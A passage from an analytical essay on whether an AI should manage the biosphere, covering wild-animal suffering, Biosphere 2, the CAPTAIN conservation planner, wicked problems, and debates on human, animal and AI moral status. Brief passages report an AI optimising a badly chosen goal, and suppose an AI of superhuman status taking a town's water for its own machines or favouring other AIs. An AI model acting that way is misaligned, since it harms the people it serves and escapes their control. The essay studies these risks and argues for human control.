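If Horta is even partly right, leaving nature alone is not neutral. A manager able to prevent a famine among deer would be making a choice if it did nothing. Many people think that allowing harm is not as bad as causing it, and that a hiker who watches a hawk take a rabbit has done nothing wrong. Yet some of them would object to a zoo that fed live rabbits to its hawks, because the zoo controls the lives of both animals. An AI in charge of the biosphere would be more like the zoo than the hiker. Wild suffering is therefore a reason to appoint a manager, but doing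 so would also make that suffering somebody's responsibility, which is a reason against the appointment for anyone who thinks nobody should bear such a responsibility.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan applied the argument to predators in "The Meat Eaters", a 2010 essay for the New York Times. He argued that people would have a moral reason to gradually replace meat-eating species with plant-eating ones if they could do so without causing more harm than they prevented. Pearce's programme for lions is a practical version of the idea. McMahan granted that the extinction of a species is a real loss, but he thought that the suffering of its prey could matter more. He also granted that trying this now would probably do more harm than good, because people understand ecosystems too poorly.

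Critics call such plans ignorant and arrogant, and greater competence answers only the first charge. An ignorant planner might remove the wolves without foreseeing that the deer would multiply, strip the young trees and starve. A competent planner would foresee the famine and prevent it or leave the wolves alone. The charge of arrogance is that nobody gave the planner the right to decide what a deer's life should be like. Competence doesn't give it that right, just as a surgeon who operates flawlessly on a patient who refused the operation still wrongs her.

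Because a deer cannot refuse intervention, McMahan's side can compare it to a baby. Parents have their babies vaccinated without consent, and few people call them arrogant. People also dam rivers and clear forests for their own benefit. The forum post argues that people who find it "unnatural" to intervene as much for animals are guilty of speciesism, giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species.

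This is a good reply to someone who would forbid all help, but a weaker defence of abolishing predators. Vaccinating a fox doesn't change how it lives, whereas abolishing predators would replace the way many animals live with one the planner prefers, and would be very hard to undo. It would also override the people who want to share the world with wolves, and the planner's skill gives them no reason to accept its judgment over their own.

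### Biosphere 2

People once tried to build and run a small biosphere. Biosphere 2, in the Arizona desert, cost between $150 million and $200 million and covered 1.27 hectares under glass. It had a rainforest, a savanna, a desert, a marsh, an ocean with a coral reef, a farm and about 4,000 species. Four men and four women shut themselves inside for two years, starting on 26 September 1991. Energy could pass through the walls, but air, water and food were not supposed to enter or leave.

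Rosen (2015) reports in *Benchmarks* that oxygen in the air fell from about 21% to 14% over 16 months, as if the crew had moved to a Himalayan peak. They had headaches and tired easily. When the crew's doctor could no longer do a simple mathematical task, the managers pumped in oxygen from outside.

The trouble began in the soil, which the builders had packed with compost and peat to grow more food. Microbes broke this material down, consuming oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. Plants normally reverse the exchange, but the glass blocked more than half the sunlight, so they could not keep up. Yet the air held far too little carbon dioxide to account for all the missing oxygen. Two geochemists, Wally Broecker and his student Jeff Severinghaus, found the rest in the building's bare concrete, which had absorbed carbon dioxide and turned it into carbonate, trapping the oxygen. This had accidentally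 protected the crew. Without the concrete, carbon dioxide might have climbed to about 22,000 parts per million in a single winter, more than sixty times the level outside.

Most of the vertebrate species died out, and so did nearly all the pollinating insects. Bees need ultraviolet light to find flowers, and the World Economic Forum's *Climate Action and Waste Reduction* (2025) suggests that the pollinators may have died because the glass blocked this light. One species of ant overran the building and killed off the other ants, the grasshoppers and the crickets. Morning glories smothered the rainforest, and dripping condensation made the desert too wet to remain much like a desert.

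Mark Nelson, one of the eight, thinks critics have judged the project by the wrong standard. In *Some Ecological and Human Lessons of Biosphere 2*, Nelson (2018) writes that the designers expected surprises and deliberately put in more species than were likely to survive. The crew pulled up invasive plants and cut the savanna grass because there were no grazing animals to do it. Nelson also shows that the building was much less stable than the Earth. It had so little air relative to its soil and vegetation that carbon stayed in its atmosphere for one to four days, compared with about three years outside. The managers did learn from their mistakes. A second crew in 1994 grew all its own food and needed no extra oxygen, though its mission lasted only about six months.

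The Earth's large oceans and deep atmosphere would help a manager of the real biosphere by absorbing small errors, but they can also hide errors for decades. If the first attempt failed, there would be no second crew to try again and nobody outside to supply oxygen. The ecologists Joel Cohen and David Tilman, whom Rosen quotes, concluded in 1996 that "there is no demonstrated alternative to maintaining the viability of Earth".

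Today's AI might have avoided some of these failures. A good model of the building's carbon would have shown the builders that the compost was a problem, and Broecker suspected the soil as soon as he saw a graph of the oxygen. The concrete is a better test of what an AI could do, because for a long time nobody thought of the walls as part of the ecosystem. An AI could search more widely for overlooked causes than a few geochemists could, though someone would still have to drill into the concrete to check. Chemistry could not have settled the crew's disagreement about what the project was for, which arose even though they had only one hectare to manage for two years. Within six months they had split into two factions, one wanting to keep to the original plan and the other wanting more ambitious science, and the factions eventually stopped speaking to each other.

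### An AI that chooses what to protect

Conservation planners usually face the narrower task of deciding which places to protect with the money they have. The best-documented AI for this is CAPTAIN, short for Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial Intelligence. Silvestro and colleagues built it in 2022, using reinforcement learning to train it in a simulated landscape divided into cells. Species in each cell reproduce, spread and die while logging, roads and a warming climate put them under growing pressure. At each step until the budget runs out, the program surveys the landscape and picks an area to protect, which reduces human disturbance there.

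The program's objective is to maximize the total value of the species that don't go extinct. If the designers give every species the same value, the program scores highest by allowing the fewest extinctions. To train it, they make many slightly altered copies of its neural network, run each through a whole simulation, and adjust the network to be more like the copies that scored best.

The team tested the trained program on 250 simulated landscapes. When it could survey the landscape at every step, it protected 26% more species on average than a policy that chose areas at random. With rougher surveys, containing the kinds of errors that volunteers make, it still protected 24.9% more. With one perfect survey at the start and none afterwards, it protected 20% more. Frequent rough surveys were therefore more useful than a single perfect one, which is encouraging for people managing places with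 little data.

The team also compared CAPTAIN with Marxan, the most widely used planning software. When both programs had to spend the whole budget at once, CAPTAIN lost fewer species in 64% of the landscapes, and its average loss was 9.2% lower. When both could add one area at a time, CAPTAIN lost fewer species in 77.2% of the landscapes, and its average loss was 18.5% lower. In a test using data for 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar, the aim was to protect a tenth of every species' range while using at most a tenth of the land. CAPTAIN succeeded in 68% of its runs and Marxan in no more than 2%.

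These gains should be discounted somewhat. The team generated its test landscapes with the same simulator it had used to train CAPTAIN. It also had to adapt Marxan to a fixed budget, because Marxan is normally used to meet a fixed target at the lowest cost. The Madagascar result is more persuasive because it uses real geography, but it concerns areas on a map, and nobody yet knows whether the trees would survive in them.

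Another of the team's experiments reveals more about AI management in general. The researchers told the program to protect as much area as possible instead of as many species. Compared with the random policy, it protected 27.6% more cells by buying the cheapest land, but 13.6% more species went extinct. The program achieved the goal it was given, but the goal was badly chosen. Governments have made similar choices, since total protected area has long been a central measure in international biodiversity targets.

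Later versions of CAPTAIN are more capable. *Beyond Expected Value* (Quintero Ossa, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 583 marine species around New Zealand. In the model, 60 species were critically endangered without protection, and five or six with it, depending on the training method. A newer learning algorithm cut training time from about 58 hours to 19. But most of the ecological improvement came from letting the program choose 50 cells at a time rather than 1,000, and the older algorithm did about as well once it could also choose 50 at a time.

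The researchers also tried training the program on its worst outcomes, so that it would prepare for bad futures. This brought no clear benefit, because the simulated futures were too alike. The model used only one climate scenario, and ten draws of random disturbance left every species in the same risk category. A manager of real oceans would need to prepare for the kinds of futures this model left out. The researchers write that such tools should inform human decision-makers, not carry out decisions.

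The 2026 restoration study shows how many value judgments can go into a single objective. CAPTAIN now scores each plan on carbon, biodiversity and cost, and people decide how much each should count. In simulations, giving biodiversity even a modest weight helped threatened species a great deal and reduced the carbon captured only slightly. Within the biodiversity score, a critically endangered species has a weight of 64 and a common one a weight of 1, so restoring land that holds the same share of each population adds about 64 times as much for the endangered species. Favouring rare species is reasonable, but choosing a weight of 64 rather than 20 is a value judgment that no experiment could settle.

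CAPTAIN is still a long way from running a biosphere. It draws up a list of places, but people have to buy the land, persuade the fishing crews and pay the rangers. The restoration version models only organisms that stay in one place, such as plants, and assumes that human disturbance ends when restoration begins. Its scores for species and carbon don't include how any animal feels. Its designers also excluded the most expensive 5% of cells, partly because restoring them might displace people. An AI with power over people would need a similar rule, or it would have to decide for itself who should move.

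Much of the basic biology is also unknown. Pollock, Kitzes and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing artificial intelligence to fill global shortfalls in biodiversity knowledge*, describe these gaps and hope that AI can help fill them. *The potential for AI to revolutionize conservation*, by a panel of 27 specialists, lists "digital twins", detailed computer models of particular ecosystems, among 21 promising ideas. The panel also warns that people could lose essential conservation skills if they rely on AI.

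### Wicked problems

Pérez-Ortiz of University College London, one of the researchers behind the New Zealand study, doubts that optimisation can solve ecological problems. An optimiser needs a goal, a way to measure progress and, usually, many chances to try. In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called problems that meet such conditions "tame" and those that don't "wicked". Pérez-Ortiz uses wind turbines as an example of a tame problem. Everyone wants more electricity, engineers understand how air flows, a meter shows the result, and engineers can turn the turbines back if a setting works badly.

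Conservation often lacks all of these. People disagree about the goal, and may change their minds as the work goes on. Each intervention changes the system, so old data become a poor guide. Some mistakes are permanent, so a manager can't learn by trial and error as a game-playing program does. People may not even agree afterwards on whether the intervention worked.

Pérez-Ortiz separates two sources of difficulty. Sometimes people share a goal but do not know how to reach it. Nearly everyone wants damaged coral reefs to recover, yet researchers can't say how a restored reef will respond to temperatures it has never experienced. In other cases people understand the system fairly well but want different things from it. Cameras that help rangers catch poachers may work as intended, but they also film local people who have always hunted in the area for food. A wildlife agency may count the arrests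 as progress while the villagers see them as persecution. Industrial farming guided by AI has both difficulties, because nobody knows its long-term effects on soil and rural life, and agribusinesses, smallholders and ecologists want different outcomes.

She also gives examples of narrow success leading to wider failure. Self-driving electric cars use less energy per mile, and one study she cites found that automation cut emissions from driving by 21% on average. But if travel becomes easier, people travel more. The same study found that over their full life, including manufacture and new infrastructure, the vehicles might emit about 8% more greenhouse gas than ordinary electric cars. Better patrols could also backfire if poachers respond by moving elsewhere or arming themselves, and if frightened villagers stop cooperating with rangers.

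Planet-centered AI, as Pérez-Ortiz calls it, would treat the health and limits of ecosystems as constraints from the start, instead of counting them only when damage reaches people. Because automated decisions are brittle in such settings, she wants AI to explore possible futures, show which goals conflict, and leave the choice to people, which is nearly the opposite of making AI the steward. Anyone who uses an AI system in the field should also decide in advance what would make them withdraw it. In the river basin, her AI would show the council how a cut of 5, 10 or 15 units would affect the fish, the harvest and the town, and the council would choose.

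Pérez-Ortiz predicts that in wicked settings, AI built for efficiency or narrow goals will more often add to instability than reduce it. She presents this as a testable claim, which so far she supports with examples rather than a systematic comparison. Because the claim is about narrow optimisers, a defender of AI stewardship could reply that a much more intelligent system would anticipate the poachers' response and the extra car journeys, and would not pursue one number at the expense of everything else.

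### What more intelligence would change

That reply is strongest where the obstacle is that people don't know enough. An AI that can read every survey, propose causes nobody has thought of and run thousands of simulations should make fewer mistakes like the compost in Biosphere 2. It could also replace the New Zealand model's single climate scenario with hundreds. This is research, and by late 2026 AI does a growing share of the research in other fields.

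But AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and software, where a computer can often check the answer and a failed attempt harms nobody. Feedback in ecology is slower and less certain. An AI cannot work out by reasoning alone how many fish live in an unsurveyed part of the ocean. AI could make surveys much cheaper, and CAPTAIN's results suggest that rough surveys may often be enough. But however fast an AI could think, it could still take decades to learn whether a new reserve had saved a slow-growing tree.

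Irreversible mistakes would become rarer but would not disappear. A careful AI could try a policy on one lake before applying it to a thousand, and store seeds and frozen cells in case it was wrong. But people learn to trust a simulation by comparing it with real events, and there would be none to compare it with the first time an AI tried something on the scale of an ocean.

Greater intelligence would help least in deciding what the goal should be. Suppose the AI in the river basin can predict everything perfectly. It predicts that leaving 15 more units of water in the river will produce 40,000 young fish, of which a few dozen will reach adulthood, and will reduce the farms' harvest by 900 tonnes of grain. Everyone accepts these predictions, but they still disagree about what to do. The holist wants the water in the river, the farmer wants it on the fields, and a follower of Horta is appalled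 at the prospect of nearly 40,000 early deaths.

Better information would settle some disputes. A farmer who opposed the cut only because he thought it would fail might change his mind. Some philosophers believe that moral questions have true answers, and they might expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to discover them. Even if these philosophers are right, the residents would have trouble recognising the true answer. They can check a forecast of the river's flow against a gauge in September, but no measurement would show whether a few dozen adult fish are worth 900 tonnes of grain. Unless the AI could persuade them, they would have to take its answer on trust or have it imposed on them.

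## Do humans deserve a higher status than other life?

Suppose the river basin floods, and the AI managing it has one rescue boat. A child is on one roof and a sheepdog is on another, and the boat can reach only one of them in time. Nearly everyone would send it to the child, but they would give different reasons. The reasons matter because AIs that acted on different ones could treat people very differently in harder cases.

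### Reason and choice

One old argument for giving humans a higher status, already prominent in Aristotle, is that they can reason. In its most influential form, published in 1785, Immanuel Kant argued that beings who can ask themselves how they ought to act have a dignity that cannot be traded for anything else, so nobody may use them merely as tools. For example, a farmer who wants her neighbour's water can ask whether taking it would be fair, and decide not to. Kant thought that animals, such as a fox that wants a hen, cannot govern themselves in this way, and that people therefore have no duties directly to them. He condemned cruelty to animals mainly because he thought it makes people crueller to each other.

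Few philosophers now follow him on animals. In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, an overview of his 2019 book *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, the Yale philosopher Shelly Kagan still bases status on capacities but makes it a matter of degree. He observes that beings have more or less of the features that give them moral standing, such as powers of thought, feeling and choice, so he thinks a being with more of them should count for more unless something special prevents it. Animals therefore count, but a person counts for more than a dog, and a dog for more than a fish.

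A higher status for humans would excuse very little of what people now do to animals, which Kagan calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions". Even if a farmer's interests counted several times as much as a cow's, crowded cattle yards could still be wrong.

Kagan's opponents think that everyone who counts at all has the same status, a view he calls unitarianism. Its slogan is "pain is pain". Willem van der Deijl explains in a review essay on Kagan's book that the two sides disagree about whether the badness of a pain depends on who feels it. It is hard to see why it should, since a burn hurts a professor no more than it hurts somebody who never learned to read. The ability to make plans does make some harms worse, because a prisoner with plans has more to lose than one without, but a unitarian can count the greater harm without giving anybody a higher status.

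Kagan replies that unitarianism has consequences most people would find absurd. This reply has some force, but it relies on what humans find absurd, and humans benefit from being ranked above other life. It therefore won't satisfy anyone who already suspects humans of bias in their own favor.

### Humans who lack these capacities

If the person on the first roof were instead a man with such severe brain damage that he understood less than the sheepdog does, most people would still send the boat to him. That choice is hard to explain if status depends on capacities.

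Some humans lack capacities that all animals lack, such as language or moral judgment, and the same is true of any other capacity used to set humans apart. Someone who ranks beings by their capacities must therefore either rank those humans with animals or admit that the ranking depends on something else. Philosophers call this the argument from marginal cases, and Peter Singer and others have used it against human privilege for half a century.

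Kagan partly accepts the first of these. He thinks that severely impaired humans do have a lower status than other people, though he admits that most of us would find this hard to accept. He softens this view with an idea he calls modal personhood. The man on the roof could have been a person in the full sense, and Kagan thinks this gives him a higher status than an animal with the same mental abilities. But it is unclear why a life that someone never had the chance to live should protect him now. The idea may also apply to too many animals. If a future gene therapy could give puppies the minds of persons, every adult dog could have been a person.

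Some ordinary adults also have better memories or more self-control than others, and if status simply follows capacities, they should count for slightly more. Kagan thinks these differences are tiny beside the gap between a person and a fly, so people could ignore them. His more robust answer, which he calls practical realism, is that moral rules are for agents with limited knowledge and motivation. People are bad at measuring minds, so they would constantly make mistakes applying a rule with a hundred levels of status. The best rules would therefore have perhaps half a dozen levels and usually assign a creature to one by its species.

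Kagan's illustrative ranking puts persons at the top, followed by dolphins and great apes, then dogs and pigs, then cows and rabbits, then fish and most birds, with insects at the bottom. All ordinary adult humans share the top level. An individual animal or person could move up or down only in an unmistakable case, such as a golden retriever that started writing poetry.

This answer is sensible as long as people apply the rules, but much less reassuring if an AI does. Kagan accepts that there could be more levels if moral agents were better at telling minds apart. An AI that had read every letter a resident ever wrote and watched her work for ten years might measure her foresight quite precisely. That would remove the practical reason for treating her as her neighbour's equal, which was only that nobody could grade them reliably. A defender of equality could answer that residents must be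 able to check the rules that govern them, and could not check these grades. That is a good reason to forbid the AI to use the grades, but it does not show that the residents are equals.

### Could an AI outrank a person?

If status depends on capacities, there is no obvious reason why humans must rank highest. Kagan accepts that there could be "superior beings" with a higher status than people, a possibility he finds humbling but not unacceptable.

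*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) considers an AI capable of a trillion times more pleasure than any human and asks whether, in an emergency, rescuers should save it before a person, as they would save a baby before a dog. The danger extends beyond emergencies. According to *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025), beings of superhuman status might acquire a legitimate claim to scarce resources even at humanity's expense. In the basin, the AI could take the town's 15 units of water to cool its own machines and have a moral argument for doing so.

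However, whether a more intelligent AI would have a higher status depends on which capacities confer status. Current AI systems surpass people at much of mathematics, but few people think this gives the systems a stronger claim to a place in the boat. An AI might also plan far better than any human but feel nothing, and someone who thinks status depends on feeling would then rank it below the sheepdog.

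People have no duty to create superior beings, so they could avoid the problem by not building them. Philosophers have already had this debate about enhanced humans. *Human enhancement and supra-personal moral status* (Douglas, 2013) describes the fear that drugs or genetic changes could produce beings who count for more than persons, leaving ordinary humans with less protection against harm. Allen Buchanan doubted both that enhancement could produce such beings and that ordinary humans would suffer if it did. Douglas argues that Buchanan's response fails but that a different one may work.

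On Buchanan's threshold view of status, anyone who can give reasons and respond to them, and so can hold others accountable and be held accountable, is a person. All persons have equal status however well they reason, so a quick-witted juror has no more rights than a slow one. An AI that could argue with the basin council would therefore have, at most, the same status as the councillors.

It is hard to explain why the line for full moral status falls where it does. Giacomo Floris and Dick Timmer (2025), in *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, examine the usual reply, that the line is merely vague. Everyone agrees that three is too young to vote and thirty is too high a minimum, and a legislature can pick eighteen without claiming that people's minds change on that birthday. But moral status is not supposed to be a convention, and far more depends on it. Physics explains why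 water freezes at zero degrees, but nobody has a comparable explanation of why one amount of rationality confers full status and a slightly smaller amount doesn't. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, similarly objects that such a line bases a major moral difference on an insignificant difference in mental ability.

Floris and Timmer keep thresholds, but they think crossing an arbitrary line can make only a moderate difference in status. Suppose full status requires a score of 5 on a scale of mental capacity. A dolphin scores 4, a three-year-old child 6 and an adult 10. Because the line could as easily have been at 4, the child can't count for much more than the dolphin. If all persons are equal, the adult counts for no more than the child, so the adult can't count for much more than the dolphin either. Anyone who wants to rank adults far above dolphins has to rank them above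 children too. Floris and Timmer prefer to keep human equality and give up the large gap.

Their argument is strongest for the most intelligent animals. A carp is much further below the threshold, so its interests could still count for far less than a person's. But the argument does show a drawback of using a threshold against a superior AI, because the equality that stops the AI from ranking above people also narrows people's lead over dolphins and apes.

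Defenders of a threshold view must also explain why differences above the threshold don't matter. In *Contingency, arbitrariness and the basis of moral equality*, Floris (2023) appeals to an attitude that people owe to everyone who has the status. The political philosopher Ian Carter argued in 2011 that respecting people involves declining to assess their abilities. That suits a courtroom or a polling station, but it would be harder for an AI manager, which might need to know a great deal about people's abilities in order to help them.

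### Persons without feelings

In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI could be a person even if it felt nothing, whereas most discussions of AI moral status concentrate on whether an AI could feel anything. They start from the American philosopher John Rawls, who wanted an account of citizenship that people of different faiths and philosophies could share. Rawls defined a person by two moral powers. The first is a capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act on them for their own sake. The second is a capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of what makes a life worthwhile.

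Neither definition mentions experience. Working out whether a water policy treats the farms fairly requires understanding, which an AI might have without an inner life. One objection is that acting from justice involves wanting to be just, and wanting involves feeling. Some theories define a desire partly by the pleasure of getting what one wants, but others require only a stable tendency to bring it about. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar point out that Rawls meant his account to avoid taking sides in such disputes, so it cannot rely on the theory that excludes AI.

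Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think that today's systems have the two powers, or that future systems will develop them by accident. Engineers would probably have to design for them, with lasting memory and stable commitments. If that happens, people could add a requirement of sentience to Rawls's account, abandon the account, give artificial persons the same rights as human ones, or accept them as persons but work out anew what they and humans owe each other. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour the last option, because an AI that can be copied or paused differs too much from a human for identical rights to make sense. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) thinks that both welfare and autonomy can confer moral standing, and that a being could have autonomy without welfare.

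Someone who cares mainly about suffering will ask how anyone could harm a person who feels nothing. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that treating a human merely as a container of good and bad feelings would be grossly inadequate. They are right, but humans have both feelings and plans, so this doesn't show that thwarting a plan wrongs anyone if nobody minds.

Even if they are right, being a person would not entitle an AI to rule. In Rawls's theory, citizens who use political power over each other owe each other a justification that all of them could reasonably accept. An artificial person that shut a farmer's sluice gate without giving her one would violate the terms of the status it claimed. On the same view, people owe the basin's cattle compassion but not justice, because cattle have neither moral power.

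### Equal consideration

Singer starts from suffering instead. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), he argued that similar interests deserve equal consideration, no matter whose they are. *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, Selter's review of Kagan's book, associates this idea with both Singer and the animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan. Singer compared speciesism with racism and sexism. A person's skin colour makes no difference to how much their toothache matters, and he saw no better reason why an animal's species should affect how much its pain matters.

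Giving two beings equal consideration can mean treating them differently. A cow has an interest in shade, room to lie down and the company of other cows, but none in learning to read, so not teaching her does her no wrong. An AI that gave teachers to the basin's children and shade to its cattle could be giving both groups equal consideration.

Under the principle, the boat should usually go to the child, because she has decades ahead of her and her parents would grieve longer than the dog's owner. Singer also thinks it is generally worse to kill a being that is aware of itself as existing over time, because such a being has more at stake. But under the principle, the man with brain damage gets no advantage for being human. If he and the dog had similar interests in surviving, neither would have priority, apart from the effects on his family. Singer has accepted conclusions of this kind, including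 some about newborn infants that many people find appalling.

Equal consideration also gives humans no protection against a being with much larger interests. Nobody may discount a person's pain, but a greater interest can still outweigh it. If an AI could enjoy a trillion times as much pleasure as a human, a consistent follower of Singer would have to count all of it.

The American philosopher Paul Taylor extended equality much further in *Respect for Nature*, published in 1986. He held that every living thing is a "teleological center of life", meaning that all its activities tend towards preserving it and realising its own good. A wheat plant, for example, turns towards the light and repairs its leaves, and drought harms the plant itself, apart from any loss to the farmer. Taylor concluded that the wheat, the farmer and every other organism have the same inherent worth. Unlike the holists,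 he attributed this worth to individual organisms.

Taylor argued that people consider themselves superior because they judge by their own standards. They value reason and art, which they are good at, but by the standard of speed they would rank well below a cheetah. He still allowed people to defend themselves against dangerous organisms and to meet their basic needs, but he thought that trivial human wants, such as a new golf course, should give way to the basic needs of other living things.

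Many people will reply that drought can't matter to wheat if nothing matters to wheat. Taylor's boundary is also a problem, because he described an organism as something that reproduces its kind, and a mule cannot reproduce. Floris and Timmer ask what reason there could be for including or excluding that ability. The argument about standards also has a gap, because without a neutral scale for comparing humans with wheat, we can't rank them as equals either.

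### Loyalty to one's own species

The British philosopher Bernard Williams, in *The Human Prejudice*, thinks it is a mistake to look for an absolute scale of importance, because the universe has no point of view and so nothing is important or unimportant to it. People who put humans first need only say that humans matter more to them, without claiming that humans rank higher on such a scale.

Critics reply that preferring humans without a further reason is a prejudice, like racism. Williams disagrees because racists who were challenged to justify themselves usually invented supporting reasons, such as false claims about intelligence. In contrast, people who hear that there are human beings in a burning building treat that fact as reason enough to send help, before they know anything else about who is inside.

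His critics want to base higher status on self-awareness or rationality instead of on being human. He then asks them why those properties matter. If they answer that people value them, people value being human as well. If they answer that the world is simply better for containing these properties, they have brought back the cosmic scale of value that everyone was supposed to have given up.

Singer can answer that suffering matters regardless of what anyone values. Utilitarians sometimes support this by imagining an ideal observer who impartially takes in all the world's suffering. Williams says this would be "an unendurable nightmare", and that anyone who really shared the observer's view and acted on it would destroy the planet to make the suffering stop. He concludes that humans must care unequally to stay sane. People can and should extend their sympathy to animals, but they do so as humans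 and don't first need to adopt a viewpoint outside human life.

His best-known argument is a thought experiment in which aliens arrive to manage humans. The aliens are benevolent, reasonable and tolerable to look at. They have much more experience of peaceful societies than humans do, and "they have found that they do need to run them". They have also learned that too much loyalty to one's own species makes a society unstable, so they will painlessly remove people's prejudices and, as far as necessary, some of their cultural peculiarities.

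Some humans would collaborate with the aliens on principle, and others would resist. Williams thinks that the resisters would be making an ethical appeal to species loyalty, and that people already rely on this loyalty whenever they help someone simply because she is human. They have never needed to spell it out because no other creature on Earth can argue with them.

Williams then challenges the collaborators with a case in which the far-sighted aliens decide that humans cannot be reformed and that this part of the universe would be better without them. Somebody who has rejected all loyalty to humanity could hardly object, since the objection might be one more prejudice. Williams writes that the only question left at that point is "Which side are you on?"

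Singer answered in 2009 and the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu in 2010. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, quotes both at length while defending Williams. Singer accepts the challenge: "I'm on the side that does what is right." He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could ever find no alternative to removing humanity, but if one did, he thinks people should overcome their tribal instinct and agree with the judge. He also objects that Williams's ideal observer notices only misery, and that an observer who also took in the world's happiness would have no reason to destroy the world. Grau replies that no sane being could take in that much suffering and then calmly weigh the pleasures against it. He may be right, but his reply concerns what a mind can bear, and an AI might be able to weigh them and stay sane.

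Savulescu thinks species membership is arbitrary, because it amounts to having certain genes or being able to interbreed. He imagines discovering that half of humanity has always been made of silicon instead of carbon. He argues that few people would care, so biology can't be what matters to them. Grau agrees about the biology but says that people use an older, everyday idea of a human being, which would include their silicon neighbours. Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also defends Williams against Savulescu.

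Savulescu allows people to resist the aliens out of self-interest, even where morality might require them to give way. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether a universal morality could justify resistance. Savulescu also concedes that, on his view, "smarter people DO have more of a right to live", and that there might be reason to create vastly superior lives rather than continue the human line.

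Singer's position is more consistent than Williams's, but both overlook a case for resisting the aliens that doesn't appeal to loyalty. A resister could say that no competent people should be ruled without its consent, and she would say the same if humans landed on the aliens' planet with plans to improve it. Williams doubts that principles shared with the aliens would protect human peculiarities, but a principle of self-government might protect them quite well. It would also leave people free to criticise their own treatment of animals.

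### Would loyalty bind the AI?

Even if Williams is right that people may favour their own species, it does not follow that an AI should favour humans. He compares loyalty to one's species with the loyalty of Basques to other Basques, which gives a Dane no reason to put Basques first. The managing AI is an outsider too, like the aliens in his thought experiment. If loyalty to one's own kind is respectable, an AI might even claim the right to be loyal to other AIs. Williams noted that no species other than humans can be moved by reasons of this sort, but an AI might be.

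The AI's builders could try to give it a reason to favour humans by making it identify with humanity, since it learned most of what it knows from human writing. But the everyday idea of a human being, even if it includes Savulescu's silicon neighbours, would have to become much broader to include a data centre. People could instead appoint the AI as their agent. A lawyer fights for her client without believing that he matters more than the other party, and an AI working for humanity could favour humans on the same terms. People could not then also expect it to be a neutral judge between the farms and the fish.

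An AI with no loyalty of its own could still respect loyalty in others, as a court lets parents spend more on their own children than on their neighbours'. It would let a father use his rowing boat to rescue his daughter before the sheepdog, or before another man's daughter. But respecting his choice would not settle which of them the AI should rescue first with its own boat.

### Made in God's image

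Many religious people would reject Williams's first step because they believe the universe does have a point of view. The book of Genesis says God made humans in his image. Williams recalls the old Christian argument that God showed the special place of humans by becoming one. On this view, people's worth doesn't vary with their abilities. The man with brain damage bears God's image as fully as a professor does, so he is better protected than he would be under any ranking by capacities.

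In Christianity and Islam, humans' higher status comes with duties. Genesis gives humans dominion over other creatures, and the historian Lynn White argued in 1967 that this belief had helped to cause the ecological crisis. Pope Francis answered such criticism in *Laudato si'*, his 2015 letter on the environment. He denied that dominion lets people do as they like with other creatures. He wrote that these creatures have their own value before God, and he stressed the verse in which God puts the first man in a garden "to till it and keep it". The Qur'an calls humans God's deputies on Earth, and many Muslims take this to mean that humans will answer to God for how they treat the Earth.

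Francis also rejected biocentrism, the view that humans have no special place among living things, partly for a practical reason. He argued that people will not feel responsible for the world unless they recognise their own unusual powers of knowledge, will and freedom. Nobody blames the carp for eating the native fish's eggs, so asking humans to restrain themselves already treats them as different from carp. This is a strong point, even for someone without religious beliefs, but it shows only that humans have special duties. Such duties do not make human lives worth more, just as a lifeguard's duties do not make his life worth more than a swimmer's.

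The most serious objection to the religious view is that its claim to special human worth relies on revelation, which people of other faiths and of no faith do not accept. Some theologians have tried to explain the image of God in terms of reason, but that brings back the problem of humans who lack it. The religious view also makes it harder to justify giving the steward's job to an AI. If God entrusted creation to humans, they might use an AI as a tool or adviser, but permanently handing over the job would be closer to abandoning their duty.

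### What an impartial AI could accept

An impartial AI would act only on reasons that don't depend on what it is or who built it. It could accept equal consideration of interests, or even Taylor's equality of all life if somebody persuaded it that a plant's good matters even though the plant feels nothing. It could also accept that capacities count. A farmer makes plans for her children and asks for reasons when the AI shuts her gate, while a carp does neither. This difference would give the AI fair grounds to put people before most animals in many conflicts. But the same grounds would cover any AI with the same capacities, and they might favour an AI with greater ones unless status stops rising above some threshold.

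Only humans could be loyal to humanity as their own kind. An AI could in principle believe that humans bear the image of God, but if it ruled believers and unbelievers on that basis, it would impose one group's faith on the other.

The man on the roof has the most to fear from this. Loyalty and faith are the strongest reasons to save him first, but an impartial AI could not act on either. It could consider only that he once had the chance to be like everyone else, which is a weak reason, and that his family would grieve, which it might weigh heavily or lightly. If the residents want the boat to go to him before the sheepdog, they will have to tell the AI so and keep enough power to make it obey.

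## How much would human interests weigh in the AI's decisions?

An AI that acts impartially for every sentient being, as Sutskever and Moret would like, has to compare a farmer's harvest with a carp's life and a cow's comfort. It can't do that without a moral weight for each kind of animal, which is the number by which a decision-maker multiplies one being's interests when comparing them with another's. The simplest objective adds up the results over all species:

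V = Σ (n × m × w)

Here V is total value, n is the number of members in a species, m is the moral weight of each member, and w is their average welfare. A person has a moral weight of 1, and welfare runs from −1 (the worst life a member of the species can have) to 1 (the best).

Suppose a village has 100 people, whose welfare averages 0.6, and 1,000 caged hens, whose welfare averages −0.5. If a hen's welfare counts 0.332 times as much as a person's, a published estimate, the people contribute 60 to total welfare and the hens −166. Moving the hens to a barn where they average −0.25 would add 83 to the total. Giving every villager the best possible life would add only 40, so the AI would start with the hens even if the two projects cost the same.

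Now suppose a hen's weight is 0.0023, roughly its number of neurons divided by a person's. The barn then adds only 0.6, so the AI puts the villagers first unless the barn is very cheap. Changing only the hens' weight has reversed the AI's priorities.

### The human share of the total

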